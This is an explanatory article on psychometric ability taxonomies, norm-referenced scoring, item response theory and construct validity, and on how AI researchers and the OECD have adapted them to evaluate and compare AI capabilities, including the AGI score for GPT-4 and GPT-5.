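# Using human ability taxonomies and norm-referenced scores to evaluate AI capabilities

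## What are ability taxonomies and norm-referenced scores?

Ability taxonomies and norm-referenced scores are tools of psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental traits. An ability taxonomy is an ordered list of mental abilities, usually a few broad ones that divide into many narrow ones. A norm-referenced score, such as a percentile or an IQ, gives a test-taker's position within a population. Psychologists developed both to describe people, and schools, clinics and armed forces have relied on them for most of a century. AI researchers and some regulators now use them too. They use the taxonomies to choose what to test in a model, and they interpret the model's results by comparing them with people's.

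Both tools start from the same raw material, the differences between people who take the same tests.

### Why test scores correlate, and what a factor is

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that one score perfectly predicts the other along a straight line and 0 means that a straight line doesn't help predict it. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's ability to discriminate with each of three senses with three people's gradings of their intelligence. All nine correlations were positive, with an average of 0.38 and a minimum of 0.25.

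Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and later evidence supports it. In *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026) gathered 47,231 correlations from the manuals of 122 test batteries and averaged them for each pair of abilities. Every average was positive, and generally above 0.30.

Spearman argued that a correlation too large to be chance indicates that the two measures have something in common. For example, if two men's wealth rises and falls together, they may both own shares in the same stock. Spearman left the question of what mental tests have in common as a different problem for later. Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of this argument, starts with a table of correlations and infers a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced them.

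The simplest version has a single factor. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of giving human tests to AI systems, write it as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's score on item or test i, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is that person's standing on the factor. The intercept αᵢ is the expected score for someone of average standing. The loading λᵢ is the number of points the score rises for each unit of ξ, and εᵢ is noise, meaning whatever affects this score and none of the others. For example, a mathematics paper might have an intercept of 60 marks and a loading of 7.5 marks per standard deviation. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread; in a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) For a pupil one standard deviation above average on the factor, the equation predicts 67.5 marks. If the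 pupil gets 70, the remaining 2.5 marks are noise.

We can't observe ξ directly, so we have to estimate the loadings from the correlations between tests. When every score is standardized to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the intercepts are zero and each loading is the correlation between the test and the factor. Two tests share only the factor in this model, so the correlation between them is the product of their loadings.

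Four school subjects from the 1904 data illustrate how to calculate a loading. Multiplying the correlation between classics and French (0.83) by the correlation between classics and English (0.78), then dividing by the correlation between French and English (0.67), gives about 0.97. The loadings of French and English cancel, so this is the square of the classics loading, which is therefore about 0.98. The same calculation gives a classics loading of 0.93 using French and mathematics, and 0.92 using English and mathematics. These three estimates are close, and they would be equal if one factor explained everything. Factor analysis chooses the loadings that together best reproduce the whole table of correlations. When the analysis also includes pitch discrimination and music, the loadings are 0.958 for classics, 0.882 for French, 0.803 for English and 0.750 for mathematics.

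| Pair of subjects | Observed correlation | Product of the two loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Classics and French | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Classics and English | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Classics and mathematics | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| French and English | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| French and mathematics | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| English and mathematics | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The four loadings reproduce the six correlations to within 0.04. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that is associated with the factor, which is 92% for classics and 56% for mathematics. The figure for classics is unusually high. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, a chapter for the OECD, Kyllonen puts the usual share for the general factor, or g, at 30 to 70% for any one test.

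A factor summarises how people differ, so finding one requires scores from many people. If every pupil in the class had the same marks, there would be no correlations to analyse and no factor, however able the pupils were. A good fit also doesn't establish that a single ability lies behind the scores. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that similar correlations would arise if the mind had many small, independent components and the tests drew on overlapping samples of them. Researchers still disagree about which account is right.

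### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

One factor is rarely enough to explain how scores correlate across a large and varied set of tests. Louis Thurstone gave college students a broader battery of tests and in 1938 reported seven narrower factors, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualisation and perceptual speed. Later work showed that his result was compatible with Spearman's, because a score can depend at once on a general factor, a group factor and something specific to the test.

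In the early 1940s Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, split general ability into fluid and crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the capacity to reason about new problems, and crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and verbal skill a person has acquired from a culture. Cattell and his student John Horn added more abilities, and Horn's later version had eight broad ones above some 80 narrow ones. In 1993 John Carroll published *Human Cognitive Abilities*, a reanalysis of 460 datasets from almost a century of research, which Horn likened to Mendeleev's periodic table. Carroll analysed each dataset with the same procedure and sorted the resulting factors into three levels. As Kyllonen notes, he relied on informed but subjective judgement to decide which factors from different studies were the same.

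The joint name came later, for practical reasons. In his history *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023), a psychologist who worked with both Horn and Carroll, recounts that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the name in 1999, when teams revising two commercial intelligence batteries needed a common vocabulary. Horn and Carroll never agreed on a single theory. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll believed it probably reflected something biological, though he conceded in print that it might be a mathematical artefact. McGrew compares the union to an arranged marriage and would prefer the plural, "CHC theories".

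The taxonomy usually has g at the top, about ten broad abilities in the middle and more than 70 narrow abilities at the base. Sources differ on the number of broad abilities. Niileksela and colleagues give 17, and longer lists like this include touch, smell and bodily movement. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones. Fluid reasoning, for example, divides into induction (finding a rule from examples), deduction and quantitative reasoning. The table below lists ten broad abilities that recur in the literature. Most of the tasks in it come from the Woodcock–Johnson battery, a commercial set of tests closely tied to the taxonomy.

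| Broad ability | What it covers | A sample task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Solving new problems without a learned method | Work out the rule behind a set of geometric figures |
| Comprehension-knowledge | Understanding and using what a culture teaches | Name familiar and unfamiliar objects in pictures |
| Short-term working memory | Holding and manipulating information for a purpose | Repeat a series of random numbers backwards |
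| Long-term storage | Laying down new memories | Learn the names of a growing cast of cartoon characters |
| Retrieval fluency | Getting at stored knowledge quickly | Say as many words as possible from a category in one minute |
| Visual processing | Using mental images to solve problems | Pick out a design after its rotation to a new position |
| Auditory processing | Distinguishing and working with sounds | Hear separate syllables and name the word they form |
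| Processing speed | Doing simple tasks fast and accurately | Circle the two identical numbers in each row, against the clock |
| Quantitative knowledge | Mathematical knowledge and skill | Solve calculations that have no story attached |
| Reading and writing | Skill with written language | Spell words |

The case for grouping tests this way also rests on correlations. Tests of the same broad ability should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of different abilities. Niileksela and colleagues found that this held, on average, for all eight cognitive abilities they examined. Critics accept the general shape of the hierarchy more readily than the number of abilities in it. The taxonomy only classifies tests by what they have in common. It doesn't explain how a mind does the tasks or how much of any ability a given job needs.

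### Position in a group, or performance against a standard

A raw score, such as 46 correct answers out of 60, means little by itself. Norm-referenced scoring interprets it by comparing it with the scores of a norm group, a sample that test developers choose to represent some population. The norm group for the third edition of the Woodcock–Johnson battery had 8,818 people, aged two to over 90. According to McGrew, the group matched the 2000 US census in region, community size, sex, race, education and occupation.

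Suppose the 60 questions are problems on fractions, and that twelve-year-olds in the norm group average 36 correct with a standard deviation of 8. A twelve-year-old who gets 46 is 10 points above the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this into a z-score:

z = (46 − 36) / 8 = 1.25

An IQ-style score is the z-score rescaled to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a z-score of 1.25 becomes 100 + 15 × 1.25, or about 119. The percentile is the percentage of the norm group that scored lower. A z-score of 1.25 corresponds to the 89th percentile if the scores follow a bell curve. Otherwise, the test developer has to count how many people in the norm group scored lower.

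The three scores carry the same information, but equal steps on one are not equal steps on another. Going from 100 to 115 on the IQ-style scale means overtaking about 34% of the population, while going from 130 to 145 means overtaking about 2%. In a sample of 8,818 people, only about a dozen would score above 145, and because test developers set norms separately for each age, even fewer would be available for any one comparison.

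Criterion-referenced scoring instead measures what a test-taker can do. The American psychologist Robert Glaser drew this contrast with norm-referenced scoring in a 1963 article on measuring what students learn. He described achievement as a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance, where a score marks a student's position regardless of how other students did.

The fractions test can serve both purposes. Suppose the school has decided that 48 correct answers show that a pupil is ready for algebra. The pupil with 46 is at the 89th percentile but not ready. If teaching then improves across the country, and a new norm group averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the same 46 answers give a z-score of −0.8, an IQ-style score of 88 and the 21st percentile. The pupil knows as much about fractions as before and is still two answers short of the mark for algebra.

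Each method has a drawback. A percentile requires a suitable group of people and changes when the group changes. The mark of 48 stays fixed, but somebody has to show that pupils above it can cope with algebra and that pupils below it struggle, which information about the average twelve-year-old can't establish.

### Item response theory

Both kinds of score in the fractions example begin with a count of correct answers, and the count depends on which questions happened to be on the paper. An easier paper would have produced a higher number. Item response theory deals with this by modelling every question, or item, separately. In a common version, the probability that a person answers an item correctly is

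P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The person's ability is θ (theta), the item's difficulty is b, and e is the constant of about 2.718. The probability of solving the item rises with ability along an S-shaped logistic curve. It is close to zero for people far below the item's difficulty, exactly one half for people whose ability equals the difficulty, and close to one for people far above it. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steep the curve is. When a is 1, someone one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance of solving it, and someone two units below has a 12% chance. When a is 2, someone one unit above has an 88% chance. In 1960, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published an influential version in which all items have the same steepness.

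This model is the one-factor model with a curve in place of the straight line, which suits answers that can only be right or wrong. Discrimination corresponds to the loading. Developers estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from a large sample's answers, and can then place a new person on the scale using a modest number of items. Two people can take different items and still receive comparable scores if the model fits and the items are calibrated to the same scale.

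The scale has no natural zero, so developers often set the average ability in the calibration sample to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 2 then means two standard deviations above that sample's average. Because items are on the same scale as people, it also means the person can solve about half of the items whose difficulty is 2. A single score can therefore be interpreted both relative to the sample (norm-referenced) and in terms of what the person can do (criterion-referenced).

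### Construct validity

None of this arithmetic shows that the fractions test measures knowledge of fractions. If the questions are long-winded, it might largely be a reading test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of how to settle such doubts. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity becomes an issue when there is no outside measure to check the test against. An employer who wants to predict sales can compare test scores with actual sales, but there is no equivalent check for anxiety or intelligence, so the evidence has to be indirect and come from several sources.

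Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students mind failing. Other correlations help to decide between the two. The scores correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Their correlations with vocational aims and social class are negligible, which would be unexpected if the test measured ambition. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that the anxiety interpretation is sound if the current theory of anxiety predicts the correlations that appeared and none of those that didn't.

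On this view, a test can come to be trusted over the measure first used to validate it. Early intelligence tests gained acceptance because they agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils. But by 1955, Cronbach and Meehl observed, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would trust the test and look for what was distorting the teachers' judgement or the child's schoolwork.

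The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, build on this account. The 2014 edition treats validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, so a test is never valid in general. The fractions test may be a good basis for placing twelve-year-olds in mathematics classes but a poor one for selecting engineers.

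Kyllonen identifies three concepts from this tradition as useful for judging machines. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the intended ability affects scores, as with long-winded questions. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow for the ability it claims to measure, such as a vocabulary test used to measure verbal ability as a whole. Teaching to the test raises a score through incidental features of the test without improving the ability. One sign of this is a score that is inconsistent with the same person's results on related tests.

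Evidence of a test's validity is also specific to the population it was collected from. Sühr and colleagues describe the development of a personality test for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. The developers choose the traits, write items to match, give them to a sample of such adults, fit the factor model, and repeat the cycle until the items work as intended. They score individuals only after this process is complete. The resulting intercepts and loadings describe that population, and whether they hold for another group, a property called measurement invariance, needs separate evidence.

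### What AI evaluators hope to borrow

AI developers can choose among thousands of tests, and most collections of tests reflect what was available or fashionable. The first reason to use a human ability taxonomy is that it justifies the selection of tasks, which Kyllonen describes as its advantage. It also lists the abilities to test, so an evaluator can see which ones a set of tests has left out.

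Human norms are also attractive because they seem to give scores a meaning. A model that solves 70% of a new benchmark might be doing badly or brilliantly, and knowing that typical adults solve 40%, or 95%, seems to settle which. Taxonomies and norms are independent of each other. CHC theory doesn't specify how much fluid reasoning counts as a lot, and anyone can compute a percentile on a test that belongs to no taxonomy.

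Researchers tend to use ability taxonomies and norm-referenced scores together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) derives ten areas of testing from CHC theory and sets the performance of a well-educated adult as the level to match in each. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists 14 abilities, drawn partly from CHC theory, and uses comparisons with human performance to interpret the results. The study is meant to help decide which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act.

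## How have lists of human abilities been used to decide what to test in AI?

At least four groups have used a list of human abilities to plan how to assess AI. Hendrycks and colleagues started from CHC theory. A team at Google DeepMind drew on experimental research into how the mind works. Songül Tolan and colleagues, and later the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries), wanted to know which jobs AI might affect. Their lists overlap, but they divide the mind differently and lead to different kinds of score.

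### The AGI score

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the full range of mental abilities, but researchers disagree about what counts as reaching it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a score from 0 to 100%, where 100% means that an AI's mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. McGrew, the psychologist who wrote the history of CHC theory, is a co-author.

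The score has ten components, each worth 10 points, that correspond closely to the ten broad abilities in the earlier table. Each component divides into narrower abilities, most of which have a counterpart in CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues test the narrow abilities separately because a model can sometimes complete a complicated task by using a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another.

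Psychologists often test induction, for example, with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and chooses the missing piece. Hendrycks and colleagues use two private sets of these puzzles, which are unlikely to be in models' training data, and present each set both as pictures and as verbal descriptions. For each format, they average a model's percentile, relative to a human population, across the two sets. The model gets no points for an average below the 50th percentile, 1 point for an average from the 50th up to the 90th, and 2 points for an average at the 90th or above. Induction is therefore worth up to 4 points across the two formats.

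Most of the other tests come from schools, clinics or AI research. For science, a model earns 1 point for getting the top grade in one Advanced Placement subject out of physics, chemistry and biology, and the full 2 points for getting it in two. American secondary-school students take these exams for university credit. For arithmetic, a model can qualify by solving more than 95% of GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. For adaptation, it must make fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a clinical test in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning.

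Long-term memory storage takes longer to test. The tester might show the model a 3,000-word story, some faces with names, or a phone number, then start a new session. After the model has had 48 hours' worth of other activity, the tester asks about the material, with internet search switched off. Without the new session, the model could look back at the earlier conversation, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as working memory.

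People do all this grading by hand. A benchmark result is seldom enough on its own, because developers sometimes train models on questions very similar to those in the test, so graders should also rephrase the questions or try similar new ones. This approach lets them switch to better tests as they appear, but it makes the score less precise. Some tasks, such as judging whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, have no numerical cut-off. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders may give different scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable.

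They applied the scheme to two OpenAI models, GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025. The numbers in brackets are the points available.

| Component | Narrow abilities | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture (2 each) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words (1), reading (3), writing (3), English usage (3) | 6 | 10 |
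| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus (2 each) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction (2), induction (4), working out what others believe (2), planning (1), adaptation (1) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text (2), sound (2), images and video (4), combinations of these (2) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations (4), stories and events (3), exact recall (3) | 0 | 0 |
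| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency (6), avoiding hallucinations (4) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception (4), generating images and video (3), visual reasoning (2), scanning (1) | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech (4), voice (3), speech sounds (1), rhythm (1), musical judgement (1) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten simple tasks, such as reading, copying and reacting to a signal (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
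| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Mathematics and reasoning account for 13 of the 30 points between the two models. Another 12 come from tasks with images or sound: 6 in auditory processing, 4 in visual processing and 2 in working memory. GPT-4 could not take in or produce images or sound as Hendrycks and colleagues assessed it, so a large part of the rise reflects new kinds of input and output.

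GPT-5 missed 43 points. The largest loss was all 10 points for long-term memory storage, because the model kept almost nothing from one session to the next. It lost 7 for speed, partly because it was often slow to answer in its "thinking" mode. It also lost all 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Earning those points requires a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, without internet access. These figures describe models from 2023 and 2025 and are a poor guide to the AI of late 2026.

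A score of zero doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability, because many of the tests are pass or fail. For deduction, the suggested passing mark is 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions, and a model that scores well above chance but below 86% might get no points. Partial scores can also be coarse. For visual perception, a model earns 2 points if it is proficient at one to four of five tasks, such as captioning pictures or spotting something odd in a video, and 4 points if it is proficient at all five.

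Hendrycks and colleagues didn't give the full set of tests to a sample of people, so the score has no norm group. It comes from a checklist with categories from human psychology, and is closer to the criterion-referenced mark of 48 in the fractions example than to a percentile. GPT-5's 57% doesn't mean that it outperformed 57% of adults or had 57% of an adult's ability. Some of the tests do use human results. The induction puzzles use percentiles, and the fluency tests, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute, require a model to match a typical well-educated adult. Several other cut-offs come from published human results, including the 86% for logic and a maximum error rate of 5.83% for transcribing clear speech.

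We don't know what a real well-educated adult would score, but it would often be less than 100%. Full marks for induction require a place in the top tenth of a human population, and full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and some multivariable calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a university degree requires. Some tasks are also poorly suited to people. Few adults could produce a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, for example. Hendrycks and colleagues use these tasks as a rough measure of imagination, but concede that machines generate images by a different process.

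Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight all ten components equally. Fluid reasoning strongly predicts people's performance on other mental tests, which might justify giving it more than a tenth of the total, but the researchers doubt that the same relationship has to hold in AI systems. They also warn against relying on the total. A system with no long-term memory storage could score 90%, and the total alone wouldn't show this kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten component scores.

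### DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier efforts, including the AGI score, for omitting parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. CHC theory relies on differences between test-takers, whereas their own list, from Google DeepMind, draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients, which can provide evidence of a mental process even if healthy people hardly differ in it.

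The list has ten entries, which they call faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back a response and switching between approaches

The last two faculties on the list, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they require several basic faculties to work together. An appendix divides each faculty further. Learning, for example, includes forming concepts, learning from reward and punishment, and learning by watching others.

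Burnell and colleagues describe what a system can achieve and leave open how it does so. For memory, they prefer to ask how much information a system can keep, for how long and how accurately, because short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain that a machine may not share. Hendrycks and colleagues instead follow CHC theory in separating working memory, storage and retrieval, and give each a tenth of the score.

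The same principle lets them add abilities that people don't have. Language models receive text directly as a sequence of numerical codes, whereas people have to see or feel the letters. Burnell and colleagues therefore list text perception separately, and say that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. They expect later versions to need more additions, since some AI systems already have senses that humans lack, such as measuring distance with laser light.

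Tools complicate this approach. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate a whole AI system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. But they also want each task to isolate one faculty. If a system can search the internet, a quiz on historical events measures its ability to search instead of its memory. Whether a task isolates memory therefore depends on how the system solves it, which they hoped to leave open. They suggest handling this test by test and giving people in any comparison the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter and switch search off for many of their tests.

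DeepMind's list omits speed, although it is a broad ability in CHC theory. Burnell and colleagues reason that an AI system's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection, and they recommend recording it on every task instead. The list also doesn't include creativity as a separate faculty, because researchers disagree about how to measure it, but several parts of creativity appear under other headings. The list also excludes propensities, which are tendencies such as taking risks. Burnell and colleagues consider these essential for judging safety but outside the scope of a list of abilities.

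Burnell and colleagues offer a plan for testing but do not score any real system. They illustrate the plan with three hypothetical systems and propose reporting real results as percentiles within a sample of adults. They hypothesize that these ten faculties are the important ones. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any of them to fail at some tasks that most people can do, but say researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance.

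Many of the necessary tests didn't exist when the plan appeared. Good benchmarks were available for problem solving, perception and world knowledge. In the blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which accompanied the paper, Burnell and Kelly (2026) identified the largest gaps as learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, which make up half the list. Google used these gaps to decide which new tests to fund, and opened a competition for tests of the five faculties on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. It offered $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries per faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000. The competition ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and the organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June.

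### Lists made for studying jobs

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks. AI researchers, meanwhile, report results on benchmarks, and few benchmarks correspond to a task that anybody does at work. Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI*, used cognitive abilities to connect the two. They compiled 14, drawing on research in psychology, animal cognition and AI:

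- memory processing
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning, sequential decision-making and acting
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- mind modelling and social interaction
- metacognition and confidence assessment

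Tolan and colleagues linked 59 general work tasks to the abilities each requires, and 328 AI benchmarks to the abilities each tests. This let them estimate an occupation's exposure to AI even if no one had built a benchmark or AI product for its particular tasks. For AI, they measured research activity around each benchmark. A high figure for visual processing therefore meant that researchers were working hard on it, but did not show that AI systems were good at it.

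The OECD also had work and education in mind when it published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025, but it rated what AI could do. It chose nine human abilities and gave each a five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 requires AI to reproduce every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025), abilities are easier for policymakers to follow than the thousands of tasks in a modern economy. They are also a fairly stable reference point, since human abilities change slowly while AI benchmarks quickly go out of date.

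A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The OECD would have preferred to base every level on formal tests with comparable results for people and machines. There were many such tests for language and vision but few for social interaction and creativity, so the experts used their own judgement where tests were lacking. The ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* (2025) describe the best AI systems of November 2024.

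| Ability | Level (1–5) | What the experts thought AI still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Sound analytical reasoning and freedom from hallucinations |
| Social interaction | 2 | Good social perception, and a body in the case of language models |
| Problem solving | 2 | Reliability on problems described in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | Work well beyond existing human knowledge, in the case of language models |
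| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The ability to evaluate its own knowledge and integrate unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Step-by-step learning from contact with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Tolerance of large changes in lighting and in the objects to be recognised |
| Manipulation | 2 | Dexterity in cluttered and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Reliable work on tasks with many steps, or alongside people |

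The experts rated the state of the art in each field separately, so the nine numbers don't all describe the same system. The 3 for creativity is for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, while language models typically reached level 2. The 2 for problem solving is for specialised software for jobs such as planning deliveries. An AGI score of 57%, by contrast, measures what one model could do.

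The ratings fall in a narrow range partly because of the method. The experts put advances that AI had already made at the lower levels and those still to come at the upper ones, and the OECD acknowledges that this indirectly led to every rating being 2 or 3. For the same reason, a 3 for vision and a 3 for language don't show that AI was equally close to people in both. The scales also treat hallucination inconsistently. AI overcomes it only at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but can already evaluate knowledge critically at level 3 on the metacognition scale. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, an inconsistency that the OECD intends to correct.

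The OECD called the indicators a beta version and planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. It had also drafted a tenth indicator, for consciousness, but left it out of the release. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares the nine abilities with the requirements of different occupations. A small gap means that AI is close to having the abilities an occupation needs. The gaps are smallest for administrative work and routine information processing, and largest for jobs that require contextual judgement, understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions. The ratings are from November 2024, which is too old to show how large these gaps are for current systems.

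### How the four lists differ

| Source | Number of abilities | Scoring | Use of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10, from CHC theory | 0 to 100%, graded by hand against cut-offs and example tasks | No sample tested on the whole set; some cut-offs from published human results |
| Burnell and colleagues | 10 (8 basic and 2 composite), from cognitive science | A separate percentile for each faculty; no real systems scored | Proposed sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education |
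| Tolan and colleagues | 14, from psychology, animal cognition and AI | Amount of AI research on each ability | Worker surveys and an occupational database to describe jobs; no human test scores |
| OECD | 9, from human psychology | Levels 1 to 5, partly by expert judgement | Full human ability as the top level; average people on some scales, experts on others |

The differences affect what an evaluator tests. Social cognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties, and social interaction is one of the OECD's nine abilities. In the AGI score, working out what others believe is worth 2 points in 100, and the few other social questions come under common sense and image captioning. Metacognition appears by name in every list except the one behind the AGI score, although that score includes 4 points for something related, avoiding hallucinations. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the AGI score but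 has no heading of its own in DeepMind's or the OECD's list. The OECD devotes two of its nine scales to physical work, while Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind apart from the body.

How abilities are divided also affects the total score when an evaluator adds the results together. If an evaluator merged the three memory components of the AGI score into one and weighted the resulting eight components equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to about 65%, because it averaged 2.7 out of 10 on the memory components and scored 49 out of 70 on the rest. Leaving out speed as well, as Burnell and colleagues do, would raise it to about 70%. The same two changes would raise GPT-4's score only from 27% to 29%, so the gap between the models would grow from 30 points to about 41 with no change in the test results.

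The correlations behind CHC theory give some reason to prefer one way of dividing abilities over another. That support is weaker where Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the categories to AI, for example by putting image generation under visual processing. Burnell and colleagues can cite experimental evidence for individual faculties, but they used their own judgement in organising it into ten faculties and treating social cognition as a composite. The OECD's experts also relied on judgement when they chose nine.

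None of the four groups set out to list dangerous abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define several kinds of high-risk AI, including systems that could create a pandemic pathogen or run a cyberattack on a power grid, and note that some could arrive before AGI. A model could therefore be dangerous in one of these ways with an AGI score well below 100%.

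## Does a map of human abilities cover what AI systems can do?

Evaluators who borrow an ability taxonomy want to know that their tests leave nothing important out. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, points out that psychologists fixed the structure of CHC theory before the AI systems under test existed, so nobody can drop the abilities a system lacks without openly revising the list. This protects against cherry-picking, but it doesn't show that the list was complete to begin with, and the way psychologists arrived at CHC theory gives a reason to doubt that it was.

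### Abilities that everyone has

Factor analysis starts from correlations, and scores can correlate only if they vary. Suppose five adults take four tests, each marked out of 10. Two consist of puzzles, and two test object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. Healthy adults have all had this understanding since early childhood. An AI system then takes the same tests.

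| Test-taker | Puzzles A | Puzzles B | Hidden objects A | Hidden objects B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Adult 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Adult 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Adult 4 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Adult 5 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| AI system | 10 | 9 | 3 | 2 |

A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (the average product of their distances from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. For the adults' puzzle scores this is 6.4 / (2.83 × 2.53), or 0.89, and a psychologist would infer a puzzle-solving factor. On the hidden-object tests every score equals the mean, so the formula gives zero divided by zero and the correlation is undefined. Real adults would make occasional slips, but if their slips on the two tests were unrelated, the correlation in a large sample would be close to zero and there would still be no factor.

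A taxonomy based on these five adults would therefore have an entry for puzzles but none for object permanence. The AI system would match the best adult on everything in the taxonomy, even though it loses track of objects that any of the adults could find. The factors depend on who takes the tests, so if the psychologist added the AI system to the sample, the two hidden-object tests would correlate perfectly and a factor would appear.

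This objection only applies to abilities in which the people tested hardly differ. People differ in how well they form new memories, so CHC theory includes long-term storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues found to be GPT-5's most serious weakness. Samples that include young children or people with brain injuries can also reveal abilities that healthy adults share, if researchers test for them, but CHC theory still has no entry for object permanence.

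### Differences between people and processes within one person

The abilities in CHC theory describe how people differ, not how a mind works. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom et al., 2009) describes two imaginary teams of extraterrestrials studying cars. One team examines a few cars closely and finds systems for storing fuel, burning it and cooling. The other compares thousands of cars and concludes that they vary in sportiness, reliability and luxury. Both teams are right, and their findings are loosely related, since a sporty car may have more cylinders. But sportiness isn't a part of a car. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar vehicle would need the first team's list, because a vehicle without a cooling system might look as sporty as any other.

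Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, imagine Einstein answering a question on an intelligence test. He reads the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and holds it in working memory. He retrieves the idea of addition from long-term memory, tries several rules, and realises that each number is the sum of the previous two. General intelligence isn't one of these steps. It helps describe why Einstein scores higher than somebody else, but the factor model doesn't explain how either of them reaches an answer. Two people with the same level of general intelligence may fail the same question for different reasons, one because he can't remember a series of patterns and the other because he can't picture a shape rotating. An evaluator likewise can't tell from an AI system's level of general ability why it failed a question.

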